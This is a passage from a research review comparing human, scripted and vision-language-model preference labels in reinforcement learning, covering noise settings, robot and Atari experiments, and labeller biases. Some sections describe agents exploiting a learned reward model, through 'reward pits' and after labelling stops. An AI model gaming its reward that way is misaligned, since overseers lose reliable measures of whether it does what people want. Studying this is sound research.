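Several scripts from 2026 fill some of these gaps. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates 30 users with different goals. For two of the paper's robots, the script scores each segment on energy efficiency, stable posture and regular gait. Each user has their own weights for these qualities and marks a segment good if its weighted score is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every user's goal is therefore still a combination of the same three measurements.

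*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) varies the reliability of its simulated experts. Each expert has its own rationality constant, usually 1 for a reliable expert, 0 for one who answers at random, and −1 for an adversary who tends to choose the worse trajectory. The researchers can mix these types, for example three reliable experts with one adversary. SimTeacher simulates a single labeller, so it cannot produce disagreement between labellers.

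In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), one of the scripts compares two actions in the same situation by their *optimal advantage*, which measures how much total reward the agent would lose by taking an action now, even if it acted perfectly afterwards. An oracle that only adds up the rewards in each clip might prefer a robot lunging forward to one walking steadily, because the lunge covers more ground before the clip ends, even if the robot is about to fall. A script based on the advantage would count the fall against the lunge, as a person probably would. But computing the advantage requires the best possible policy as well as the true reward, so the script is practical only for tasks that researchers can already solve.

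### Setting the amount of noise

Only the product of β and the reward affects the answers, so a rationality constant of 1 produces different amounts of noise at different reward scales. If every reward in the walking example were ten times larger, Stoc's chance of choosing the worse clip would fall from 12% to about two in a billion. Lee and colleagues adjust their thresholds to each task's scale but leave β at 1 for every task, so Stoc may make many mistakes on one task and almost none on another.

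Kim and colleagues have the opposite problem with noise types adapted from *B-Pref*. They apply one of five types, chosen at random, to each label. Their version of Stoc compares a segment's score with the cut-off of 0.5, so the difference never exceeds 0.5. With β = 1, even a perfect segment has only a 62% chance of being marked good, and labels for less extreme segments are closer to random. The milder of their two noise settings changes 16% of all labels. Stoc should account for at least 7.5 percentage points of this, although it applies to only a fifth of the labels.

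In *B-Pref*, the scripted labeller skips only pairs of poor segments. Kim and colleagues instead remove 10% or 25% of the eligible labels at random. Good and bad segments are then equally likely to lose their labels, so the script cannot show what happens when people decline to judge a particular kind of clip.

Rescaling the rewards makes the noise easier to control. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* converts returns to units of standard deviation. An expert with β = 1 then errs on 27% of pairs whose returns differ by one standard deviation, a fairly high rate for an expert labelled reliable. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead scales the reward until the Bradley–Terry model predicts the correct preference with an average probability of 0.9 over a set of pairs. A script that sampled its answers from this model would err on about 10% of those pairs.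 The error rate would be higher if the algorithm mainly queried close pairs, as *B-Pref*'s selection by disagreement tends to do.

In all four papers, as in *B-Pref*, the researchers chose the settings instead of estimating them from human answers. Estimating them would require people to compare clips from a task with a known reward, as in Metcalf and colleagues' data, which have 50 votes on each pair. The share of votes that agree with the true reward should rise with the reward gap and then level off. If it levels off at 90%, the flip rate is about 0.1, because people get even very obvious pairs wrong one time in ten. If agreement is 80% at a gap of 2, SimTeacher's label formula gives 0.8 = 0.1 + 0.8P, so P is 0.875 and β is about 1. A script with these settings would match how often people err at each gap, but it would miss errors that depend on what the clip shows.

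*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* instead trains people to answer more like a script. One group learned to add up rewards, as the scripted oracle does, and another learned to judge clips by *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When the learning algorithm also assumed that preferences follow regret, rewards learned from the regret group's answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from an untrained control group's answers. Training people to add up rewards led to comparatively poor performance.

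## Testing whether scripted labels stand in for human ones

Researchers who use scripted labels usually want to know which learning method is best, so it doesn't matter if agents perform somewhat better or worse than they would with human labels, as long as the same method performs best with both. Most direct comparisons train only one method, once with each kind of label, and measure how well the agents do, so they can't show whether the best method would be the same.

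### Early results on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues used 700 human labels for each of eight simulated robot tasks and compared the results with those from 350, 700 and 1,400 labels from the scripted oracle. Depending on the task, 700 human labels were about as useful as 350 to 700 scripted ones. On seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels usually did as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on 5,500 scripted labels, and often matched agents trained on 3,300.

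These ratios are rough because Christiano and colleagues compared only one human run per task with an average of several scripted runs. Suppose scores on a task vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. Even if both kinds of label were equally good, one human run could land 20 points above or below the average of five scripted runs. The labellers also differed between tasks. Contractors labelled most of the robot tasks, but one of the paper's authors labelled Reacher and Cheetah for lack of time.

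Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons why human labels did slightly worse than scripted ones on Atari: people made mistakes, contractors labelling the same run disagreed with each other, and labels arrived at an uneven rate, which concentrated them on a narrow range of situations. The third reason is unrelated to human judgement, because scripted labels that arrived at the same uneven rate would have the same problem. A fairer comparison would have delayed the scripted labels to match the timing of the human ones.

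Ibarz and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine Atari games, this time giving the agent recordings of a skilled player as well as up to 6,800 labels. Human labels gave better results than scripted ones only in BeamRider. Results were similar in most games and clearly worse with human labels in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and hard to reach. The scripted results were averages of three runs, but each game again had only one human run with the full set of labels.

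Ibarz and colleagues also investigated why human labels did worse. An agent can do badly with scripted labels because the reward model fits the labels poorly or the agent fails to maximise the learned reward. With human labels, it can also do badly because people make mistakes or want something other than a high score. To separate these causes, they compared the learned reward with the game score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. In Qbert, where the player colours tiles by hopping on them, the reward model trained on human labels did not distinguish covering one tile from covering two in a short stretch. Over 1,000 steps, the learned reward followed the score well, so the missing detail did little harm.

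Labelling mistakes probably explain little of the shortfall in Breakout and Pong. Ibarz and colleagues estimated their labellers' error rate at 5–10%, and when they added errors at that rate to scripted labels, performance fell much only in Montezuma's Revenge. The more likely cause is the labeller's preference for hitting the ball rather than scoring, mentioned earlier.

### When rewarding progress helps

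People often prefer a clip because the agent is getting closer to success, even if it has not succeeded yet. These labels produce *reward shaping*, which is extra reward for behaviour that leads towards the goal. This shaping is the main reason human labels sometimes work better than scripted ones.

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, human labels clearly outperformed scripted ones on the Ant task, apparently because the contractors preferred an upright Ant. In Enduro, human labels even beat training on the true reward. The agent explored by trying random actions, which rarely got it past another car, so it seldom scored and a script had little basis for preferring one clip to another. People rewarded progress towards passing a car, so the agent could improve before it had overtaken any.

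The advantage in Enduro depended on the learning algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues used a different one, and their agent scored about 1,600 from scripted labels alone, without demonstrations. They list a score of 0 for Christiano and colleagues' agent, also with scripted labels. Shaping made up for poor exploration, so it was less necessary for an algorithm that could already learn to overtake.

Shaping can also go wrong. Ibarz and colleagues expected it to help most in games that are hard to explore, and their labeller preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. But these labels created what they call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour, probably because the reward model received only four consecutive frames as input. If the model learned to reward being near an unexplored door, it would give the same reward on every visit,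 and the agent could collect that reward indefinitely without going through.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller also marked down clips in which the character died, although the game itself does not penalise deaths. The agent became passive. An agent can stay alive by doing nothing, whereas an Ant that learns to stand upright has learned part of walking well.

### Fifty votes on every pair

Metcalf and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of human and scripted labels. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, using PEBBLE with an extra training objective that teaches the reward model how the robot's movements unfold. Each task had ten rounds of labelling, one every 20,000 steps. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs, and the most common answer became the label. The reward model then trained on 100 of these pairs. The scripted labels came from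 the oracle.

2,033 people from 46 countries cast about 280,000 votes. The majority label is much less noisy than one contractor's answer, because independent mistakes mostly cancel out among 50 people. If each person were right 70% of the time on a two-way choice and erred independently, the majority would almost always be right. But a bias shared by most of them would remain in the majority label. The study therefore tests what a crowd prefers, and provides less evidence about the labels a single person would produce.

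The agents differed from the second round onwards, so the people and the script were no longer labelling the same clips. Metcalf and colleagues therefore ran a test on the first round, when all agents had behaved identically. They set aside the 27 "cannot tell" pairs and gave the other 173 both human and scripted labels. They then trained a reward model on each set of labels, and trained agents on the resulting rewards for 20,000 steps. The table shows the normalised returns from this test and from the full training runs.

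| Stage | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test after the first round | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Scripted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Full training, up to the last round | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Full training, after the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that human labels are better at the start of training and scripted labels are better at the end. The evidence for the early advantage is thin because it appears only in the first-round test, while the averages for the first 190,000 steps of full training are almost equal on all three tasks. The high figures in the first-round test can also mislead, because the agent trained on the true reward had little training at that point too. A value of 1.01 for running means only that the two agents performed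 equally well, and both may have run badly.

The advantage of scripted labels after the last round is easier to believe, at least for standing, where the gap of 0.35 is about ten times the reported standard deviations. For running, the gap is only 0.07.

But the ten human-labelled runs per task were probably not independent. Collecting 50 votes on each of 200 pairs, for ten rounds and three tasks, takes 300,000 votes, which is roughly the number collected. That is enough for only one set of pairs per task and round, so the runs must have shared these pairs, each drawing its own random 100. If the pairs were uninformative, all ten runs would have performed worse, and the spread between them would not show it.

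### Do ties explain the early advantage?

The crowd often voted for a tie on the first-round pairs, whereas the script never did. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that this is why human labels did better. This is plausible because early clips mostly show a robot flailing, so the script was picking winners based on tiny differences in reward, and because Lee and colleagues' Equal labeller, which ties such pairs, sometimes beat the oracle.

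The pattern across tasks does not support this explanation, though. The share of ties was similar for standing, walking and running, but the advantage of human labels was 0.12, 0.18 and 0.05 respectively. Something else must account for the differences between tasks, and it could also account for the advantage itself. People may have favoured clips in which the robot was moving its legs into position beneath its body, which would be shaping. The advantage for running may not be a real effect, since Metcalf and colleagues treat a larger difference of 0.07 between two other results on that task as within one standard deviation.

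They could test the explanation without collecting more votes by changing the scripted labels to ties on exactly the pairs that the crowd called ties, then training again. If ties are the cause, most of the gap should close. A second version could use the Equal labeller, which calls a tie when the difference in reward is below a threshold and is also among the scripts in *RIME* (2024), a study of learning from unreliable labels. If the crowd's ties helped but the Equal labeller's did not, the benefit would depend on which clips people see as equal.

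Metcalf and colleagues tested whether to train the reward model only on pairs that people agreed on. After the first round, they trained it on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random. High-agreement pairs gave normalised returns of 0.55 for standing, 0.56 for walking and 1.08 for running, while random pairs gave 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01. Low-agreement pairs gave the worst returns on all three tasks, at 0.44, 0.49 and 0.87.

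Cleaner labels did not help. People agree most on obvious pairs, so selecting for high agreement removes the close comparisons from which a reward model could learn finer distinctions. Low-agreement pairs have less reliable labels, because many of their majorities depend on a few votes. The two sets also overlapped. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the 100 with the highest agreement and the 100 with the lowest had 27 pairs in common.

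### How often the crowd and the script agreed

The crowd's label matched the script's on 71% of first-round pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The script's labels never included ties, so every tie from the crowd counted as a mismatch. If the crowd had tied a fifth of the pairs, the match rate could not have exceeded 80%. On the pairs where the crowd chose a clip, it would then have agreed with the script 94% of the time for walking and 73% for running.

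Human and scripted labels matched least on running, but the difference in performance was also smallest there. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that labels need not match for agents to perform similarly. This is probably true in general, because labels can differ on close pairs without changing the learned behaviour much. But the first-round test is weak support for it, because an agent that has barely begun to learn running will score about the same under many different rewards.

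The test also leaves out the 27 pairs people could not judge. In an ordinary experiment, a script would have labelled them, and its labels might have helped or harmed the agent. The comparison therefore shows how human and scripted labels differ when people can answer, but not how "don't know" answers affect the agent.

### Why scripted labels did better at the end

Metcalf and colleagues believe that people can no longer guide the agent once its behaviour gets close to the goal, because the clips become too similar. Some of their data for walking and running fit this. The share of ties began to rise again after about 110,000 steps, and for walking, agreement between the human and scripted labels fell in the last two rounds.

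The data for standing point the other way, although scripted labels had by far their largest advantage there. People increasingly preferred one clip to the other instead of calling a tie, and by the eighth round they agreed strongly on most pairs. Across all tasks, agreement measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 to 0.45. Metcalf and colleagues say at one point that the rise suggests comparing clips became easier, which conflicts with their explanation. Over the whole of training, the crowd also matched the script least on standing. People who agree with each other but not with the script are probably not guessing. They may share a misperception or have a different idea of what good standing looks like. For example, they might accept a steady crouch that earns little task reward.

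Another possible explanation is that the human-trained agents learned to exploit their reward models after labelling stopped. The gap opened at step 190,000, after the last round of labels, and the agents trained for another 310,000 steps with no new labels to correct the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents can learn to exploit a reward model that no longer changes. Labelling stopped for the scripted agents too, so their reward models must have held up better, but the last round of human labels need not have been worse than earlier ones. A few more rounds of labels would have shown whether the human-trained agents could recover.

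### The reward that wrote the labels also scores the agents

Christiano and colleagues, Ibarz and colleagues, and Metcalf and colleagues all measure success by the true task reward, which the script also uses to answer comparisons. An agent trained on scripted labels therefore learns from the same reward it is scored on. If people want something slightly different, an agent that does what they want scores lower.

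Suppose people judge a walking robot by both speed and steadiness, but the task reward measures only speed. A robot trained on human labels might slow down by 10% and stop stumbling. All the labellers would call this an improvement, but the robot's normalised return would fall from 1 to 0.9, as it might if the labels contained mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues say that a known reward can measure an agent's success if the preferences come from that reward, and that otherwise researchers can only judge how well the behaviour satisfies people. By that standard, the task reward is not a proper measure of success in Ant or Enduro, where people's preferences clearly differed from it.

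In Metcalf and colleagues' example of walking learned from human labels, the robot is running, since both its feet leave the ground at once. Yet agents trained on human labels for this task reached a normalised return of 0.80 late in training, so the task reward apparently does not require walking. We cannot tell from the return whether people preferred the run or failed to notice it.

The objection applies mainly to results in which human labels do worse. When an agent trained on human labels earns more task reward, as with Ant, it does so despite the bias, which makes the result more convincing. Some low scores are also real failures, even if the labeller had a different goal. For example, nobody wanted a passive agent in Montezuma's Revenge, even if it resulted from a labeller's dislike of deaths.

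### Comparisons on recorded behaviour

Several later studies train agents entirely on recorded behaviour, a set-up known as *offline reinforcement learning*. People label pairs of recorded clips, the reward model assigns a reward to every recorded step, and the agent learns from these without acting in the environment. Human and scripted labellers can judge exactly the same clips without waiting for an agent to produce new ones. But these studies cannot show what happens when an agent moves into situations that nobody has labelled.

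*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compares three kinds of reward model. The standard one rewards each step by itself and adds up the rewards, as in the Bradley–Terry model described earlier. The second, a recurrent network, also takes earlier steps into account. The third does the same with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and gives some steps more weight than others. The tasks were getting an Ant robot through a maze, making a robot walk or hop, and handling objects with a robot arm. Each result in the table is an average over four datasets, with eight runs each. A score of 100 means expert performance on the maze and walking or hopping tasks, and success on every attempt on the arm tasks.

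| Tasks | Labels | Standard model | Recurrent model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Scripted | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| | Human | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Walking and hopping | Scripted | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| | Human | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| | Human | 73 | 69 | 75 |

With human labels, the standard and recurrent models did worse on every group of tasks than with scripted labels, while the transformer did about as well. A likely reason is that a scripted oracle adds up the reward of each step, and the standard model assumes that labellers do exactly this. People may instead reject a whole clip because of one fall, which is hard to represent as a sum of separate rewards. An experiment with scripted labels alone would therefore have made the standard model look more reliable than it is.

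The table is not good evidence that the ranking of methods changes with the type of label. For walking and hopping, the recurrent model ranks first with scripted labels but not with human ones. This difference depends on a single dataset, in which the transformer scored 39 with scripted labels and the recurrent model 86, with standard deviations of about 30 and 38. Without that dataset, the transformer leads by 94 to 85 with scripted labels and by 89 to 82 with human ones.

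Kim, Park and colleagues also measured how often people and the script agreed, and found high disagreement on all tasks. In one maze example, the scripted label favored an Ant that was closer to the goal even though the Ant had flipped over. In a walking example, the scripted label took no account of a fall. The instructions were to mark down clips like these, so at least some of the disagreement reflects what the task reward leaves out.

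The labellers were the paper's authors, who knew the tasks and the purpose of the experiment. They could choose a neutral answer if they could not decide, and the reward model treated that answer as a tie. The human labels therefore contain ties that other studies would have discarded as "don't know" answers.

### Crowds, driving and the choice of algorithm

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) paid a larger and less expert group, about 100 people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning, to label pairs. They showed the labellers five worked examples for each task. They also mixed in pairs that experts had labelled, and discarded the work of people who got too many of these wrong. In a trial on a driving task, the examples and the filter raised agreement with the experts to 98%.

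This makes the labels reliable, but it also selects people who think like the researchers. Some of the discarded labellers may have had different priorities rather than made mistakes.

Yuan and colleagues tested three learning algorithms with two reward models, one standard and one a transformer, on recorded robot behaviour. They report averages for three groups of tasks, which gives 18 comparisons between crowd and scripted labels. Scripted labels did better in eight of the nine comparisons with the standard model, but crowd labels did better in six of the nine with the transformer. Many of the differences are small and each score averages only three runs, but as in Kim, Park and colleagues' results, scripted labels had the advantage when the reward model assumed that labellers add up rewards.

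The learning algorithm mattered too. Scripted labels came out slightly ahead in all three comparisons that used the transformer with an algorithm called IQL, but crowd labels came out ahead with the other two algorithms, CQL and TD3BC. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) also found that the effect of the labels varied by algorithm. The transformer combined with CQL did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, while the same reward model combined with IQL performed similarly with both. The paper concludes that researchers should not treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable. Its results also suggest that a comparison made with one algorithm may not hold for another.

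Yuan and colleagues also tested five Atari games with 2,000 pairs each and report that crowd labels consistently did better. In Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the differences were far smaller than the variation between runs. Crowd labels led by 11,302 to 8,171 in Qbert and by 33.5 to 3.0 in Breakout. The Breakout gap suggests a failure of the scripted labels in this set-up more than a strength of the crowd labels, because training on the true reward scored 80 and Christiano and colleagues' agents had reached at least 20 with scripted labels. One possible cause is that few of the randomly chosen clips showed any points being scored.

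These results reverse earlier ones on the same games. Christiano and colleagues' agent never got past the first level of Qbert with human labels, and Ibarz and colleagues found human labels clearly worse in Breakout. The later agents learned from recorded play, so they did not have to discover good behaviour, and their labels had been filtered. The difficulty of judging Qbert is evidently not the only factor in whether human or scripted labels work better there.

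The driving results are the most interesting because Yuan and colleagues scored the agents by how often they completed the task, rather than by the reward that produced the scripted labels. That reward combined eight factors, including several penalties. Across three driving situations, agents succeeded 71% of the time with crowd labels, 63% with scripted labels and 70% when trained directly on the reward. Most of the difference came from turning left across traffic, where the success rate was 70% with crowd labels, 52% with scripted labels and 53% with the reward itself. In that situation, the written reward was a poor guide to success, and labels scripted from it had the same faults. Agents trained on crowd labels also drove more cautiously and followed the rules more closely.

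Kim, Park and colleagues also measured success rates for the robot arm. Scripted labels led to slightly higher rates than human labels with all three reward models.

### The same labels in a different method

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the learning method. It reports average scores of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones, over five runs per dataset. The two kinds of label gave nearly equal results on the robot-arm tasks, where the human labels came from four people without a robotics background. For the walking and hopping tasks, the researchers reused human labels from Kim, Park and colleagues.

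Most of the difference in the averages comes from one walking dataset, where the score fell from 108 with scripted labels to 91 with human ones. Kim, Park and colleagues had tested their transformer on the same dataset, and it scored 110 with either kind of label, so the human labels can't be the whole reason for the drop.

The reported figures should be treated with some caution. The text mentions six datasets but the results list seven, and two of the robot-arm tasks have exactly the same scripted score and standard deviation, which may be a copying error.

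### Does the better method stay better?

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to testing whether scripted labels serve their usual purpose. Their method, SDP, first trains the reward model to give random behaviour the lowest reward. Using scripted labels, they added SDP to four existing algorithms on nine tasks and found a significant improvement in 23 of the 36 combinations.

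They then asked 16 people to label comparisons for PEBBLE with and without SDP on two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. Each person trained one agent with each method, using 40 or 48 labels per agent. SDP did significantly better on both tasks, either in final performance or over the course of training. On the cart task, it also performed about as well with human labels as with scripted ones.

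The method that did better with scripted labels also did better with human ones. Different people labelled different runs, so the results include variation between labellers, which a single human run could not show. But the tasks were chosen because they need few labels, and SDP's benefit comes from a step that doesn't involve the labeller, so there was little reason to expect people to reverse the result. A method that changes how the reward model interprets the answers, as the transformer does, would be a harder test.

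Few studies test whether scripted labels can stand in for human ones. Muslimani and Taylor reviewed 45 studies of preference learning published between 2012 and 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their method on people other than the authors. Of the studies that had, only 41% included non-experts.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs several independent human runs, each with labels on its own agent's behaviour. Answering 700 comparisons for each of ten runs takes six to ten hours in total, which would cost about 50 dollars at the wage Christiano and colleagues assumed. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, comparing ten human runs with ten scripted ones would detect differences of about 9 points, whereas a single human run would detect only differences of 20 or more. Metcalf and colleagues' 280,000 votes could have supplied more than 90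 separate runs per task with one vote per pair. The individual labels would have been noisier, but the results would have shown how much agents vary from one labeller to another.

People and the script should also label the same pairs at several points in training, not only in the first round. Training a separate reward model on each set of labels would isolate the effect of the labels themselves. Full training runs are still necessary because labels also determine which behaviour the agent tries next, but these runs mix the two effects.

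The test should include other scripted labellers besides an oracle. Adding an Equal labeller would show how much of any difference comes from ties, and adding a script that answers on the contractors' schedule would show how much comes from timing. If people decline to answer some pairs, the script should label only the pairs they answered in one version of the test and every pair in another.

To find out whether scripted labels lead to the right choice of method, researchers have to run at least two methods with both kinds of label. The methods should differ in what they assume about the labeller, because scripted labels are most likely to give misleading results when those assumptions differ.

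The agents also need a score that does not come from the reward used to generate the scripted labels. This could be a success rate, or people could say which agent they prefer without being told how each was trained. Kim, Park and colleagues compared their three reward models this way on the maze tasks, acting as the judges themselves, and preferred the agents trained with the transformer. They used the procedure only for agents trained on human labels, but it could also compare those agents with ones trained on scripted labels.

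Comparing people's judgements of the trained agents with the task reward would separate explanations that the existing studies cannot. If agents trained on human labels earn less reward but people prefer them, the labellers wanted something that the reward leaves out. If people also like them less, the labels contained mistakes or the method failed to learn from them. The judges should not be the people who labelled the training clips, because a labeller with an unusual standard would approve of an agent that had learned it.

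## Using vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. Given a written goal and two images, it can be used to pick the image closer to the goal. This removes the need for a hand-written reward function or a person to watch clips.

### RL-VLM-F, step by step

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, put such a model in the labeller's place in PEBBLE. The only thing they write for a new task is a short description of the goal, such as "to open the drawer". On the robot-arm tasks, the algorithm draws 40 random pairs of images from the agent's experience every 4,000 steps and queries the model twice about each pair:

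1. The first prompt shows both images and has three questions: what is in image 1, what is in image 2, and whether they differ in terms of achieving the goal. The model answers in free text.
2. The second prompt repeats the questions and the model's answers, without the images, and requests a single number: 0 if image 1 is better, 1 if image 2 is better, and −1 if "the text is unsure or there is no difference".

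The algorithm drops every pair labelled −1 and trains the reward model on the rest with the usual loss. Each segment is a single image, so the model predicts one reward per segment and does not need to sum rewards.

A mistake in the first answer usually carries over into the label, because the second prompt contains only text. But when Wang and colleagues skipped the first stage and asked for the label directly, success fell on three of four tasks.

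Wang and colleagues tested seven tasks, including balancing a pole, straightening a rope and moving objects with a robot arm. On every task except folding a cloth, agents did at least as well with the model's labels as with labels from the true reward. The model's labels did better for sweeping a cube into a hole, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the true reward was at fault because it also gives credit for grasping the cube. On every task, asking the model to score single images from 0 to 1 worked worse than asking it for comparisons.

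To make the robot-arm images easy to judge, the researchers centred the camera on the object, started the gripper close to it and made the robot invisible. The method assumes that one image can show how well the agent is doing. That is true of a drawer task but not of a walking robot, because a still image doesn't show which way the robot is moving.

### How often the labels are right

Three later studies compared models' labels with reference answers. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 100 pairs of images per task. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had the model compare clips, showing it the first, middle and last frame of each. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) used two small models that run on a single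 graphics card. The ranges in the table are across tasks.

| Study | Model | Labels that match the reference | "No preference" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70–91% | Counted as "image 1" |
| Luu and colleagues | Gemini | 69–81% | 3–36% |
| Müller and Kudenko | Qwen3-VL | 60–75% | 6–7% |
| Müller and Kudenko | Ovis2 | 48–59% | 0–1% |

Guessing would score about 50%. The rows can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks and pairs differ. Müller and Kudenko tested every possible pair from a few short runs, so many of their pairs were nearly identical. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

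The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. On the Minecraft task of milking a cow, the small model Phi-3.5 was right on 90% of pairs when it had to answer yes or no, but on only 58% when it could also answer "unsure". Step-by-step questions raised Gemini's accuracy from 73% to 87% on a football task but lowered it from 82% to 62% on fighting a spider. Chen and colleagues' main results combine figures from different prompts. With the short prompt used for training, Gemini's accuracy on moving a glass of water was 58%, rather than the 70% in the main results. Their agents still learned to move the glass reliably.

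Accuracy also depends on how different the two images are. Wang and colleagues sorted pairs into ten groups by the difference in task progress. As the difference grew, the model gave more correct labels and fewer wrong or "no preference" answers. The trend was clearest for the pole, drawer and football tasks. Selecting pairs by disagreement would therefore probably make the model's labels less accurate.

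None of these figures measures agreement with people. In Metcalf and colleagues' study, the crowd matched the script on 58–75% of pairs, so the script's answer is not a reliable substitute for a human one. If a model and a crowd each match the script on 70% of pairs, with no ties, they could agree with each other on anywhere from 40% to 100% of pairs, depending on how often they differ from the script on the same pairs. A model that marks down a flipped-over robot might match the script less often for the same reason people would.

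### A habit of choosing the second image

Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task and had the models compare all 10,000 ordered pairs, so each image appeared equally often in first and second place. Ovis2 chose the second image at least 80% of the time on all four of its tasks, and 9,361 times on a window-opening task. Qwen3-VL had a weaker bias, towards the first image on two tasks and the second on another.

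The 10,000 pairs included 100 pairs of identical images. On two tasks Ovis2 never answered "no preference", so it must have chosen one image over the other in all 100.

Ovis2's labels for the window task still contain some information. They were right 54.7% of the time, while always answering "second" would have been right 49.5% of the time. The difference comes from the 639 pairs on which Ovis2 chose the first image, and the totals imply that between 83% and 91% of those choices were correct. The model apparently identified some clear cases and otherwise defaulted to "second".

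Asking about each pair in both orders would expose this bias. An answer is consistent only if the model says "first" in one order and "second" in the other, so at most 639 of the 4,950 distinct pairs, or 13%, could have consistent answers. Asking in both orders would double the number of queries, and keeping only the consistent answers would discard most of the labels, but the remaining ones would probably be much more accurate.

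If the order is random and each pair appears once, the habit has the same effect as straightlining by a person. It dilutes the correct labels but does not train the reward model towards a false preference.

### When a model declines to choose

RL-VLM-F uses the label −1 for both "unsure" and "no difference", which Christiano and colleagues' contractors reported with separate keys. The algorithm discards pairs labelled −1, including any that a human labeller might have called a tie.

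How often a model declines to choose varies widely. In Luu and colleagues' data, the model answered "equal" for 3% of pairs when the task was opening a drawer and 36% when it was sliding a plate. The plate task also had the most accurate labels, at 81% compared with about 70% on the other three tasks, which would be expected if the model was declining the hard pairs. Leaving out the "equal" answers raised average success on all four tasks by 1 to 5 percentage points, but the error ranges overlap.

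Models may also decline to choose too rarely. *DAPPER* (2025) included an "uncertain" option in its prompt for comparing videos of a robot, and reports that models used in place of human labellers are often overconfident. In an extreme case, Ovis2 chose between identical images.

Müller and Kudenko suggest that fewer "no preference" answers could indicate better labels because, they say, each model gave fewer of them on tasks where it was more accurate. Their figures only partly support this, since Qwen3-VL answered "no preference" least often on the task where its accuracy was in the middle. Ranking models this way would also have favoured Ovis2, which almost never answered "no preference" but was hardly better than chance.

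Chen and colleagues train two networks on the same labels. One scores single images, and its loss ignores "no preference" answers. The other compares two images directly. For this network, they change every "no preference" to "image 1 is better", which biases it towards whichever image comes first. A second step largely cancels this bias by rewarding the agent for progress only if the network ranks the newer image higher in both orders. When two images look alike, the network picks the first one each time, so the two results conflict and the reward is zero. Performance dropped notably without this check.

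### Sending uncertain pairs to a better labeller

A model that takes little compute can label most pairs and leave the doubtful ones to a more reliable labeller. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) uses an embedding model, which measures how well an image matches a sentence but cannot answer questions. The method scores every image in each clip against the task description and labels the clip with the higher total as preferred.

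The algorithm then compares each label with the reward model's prediction. It keeps labels that roughly fit the prediction and reverses those that contradict it very strongly. A later version of the method reverses labels to which the reward model gives a probability below one in a thousand. The algorithm sends some of the pairs in between to the better labeller, whose answers also help adjust the embedding model.

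On five robot-arm tasks, this method matched PEBBLE's performance with 1,000 of the better labels instead of 2,000. Training on the embedding model's labels alone failed, even after filtering, because the reward model had learned from the same bad labels and could not detect them. The later version, *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), needed 50–80% fewer of the better labels on eight tasks. It also halved the number of queries when the better labeller was a large vision-language model.

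The 2025 paper describes the better labels as human, but the savings may not hold with people. In the 2026 experiments, PEBBLE used up to 30,000 labels, which would take one person 33 hours at four seconds each. Most of them probably came from a script, which answers every question. Doubtful pairs are likely to include many clips that look alike, and people would decline to compare some of these. If they declined 30% of the questions, 1,000 usable labels would take about 1,430 questions. The saving over 2,000 questions that people could always answer would then shrink from 50% to 29%.

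### People, scripts and models compared

| | People | Scripts | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the true reward | None: they go by the instructions and what they can see | Full | None: they go by the goal description and the images |
| Errors | Slips, fatigue, shared misjudgements, different priorities | None, or those the researcher programs | More on similar images, a preference for one position, failures on particular tasks |
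| "Don't know" | Can have many reasons, and the answer rarely records which | Follows a rule, such as low reward in both clips | 0–36% of answers, usually "unsure" and "no difference" combined |
| Cost | Three to five seconds of paid time per answer | Almost nothing once someone has written the reward | From under half a second to about five seconds per query for most models, plus fees for commercial ones |

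Large vision-language models label no faster than people, but nobody has to be present while they run. Luu and colleagues' 10,000 queries took about ten hours, or 3.6 seconds each. Methods that compare single images also need more labels, and Wang and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 per robot-arm task. Ghosh and colleagues report five seconds per query for a large model, and at that rate 20,000 labels would take about 28 hours. Their embedding model takes less than 0.009 seconds per label.

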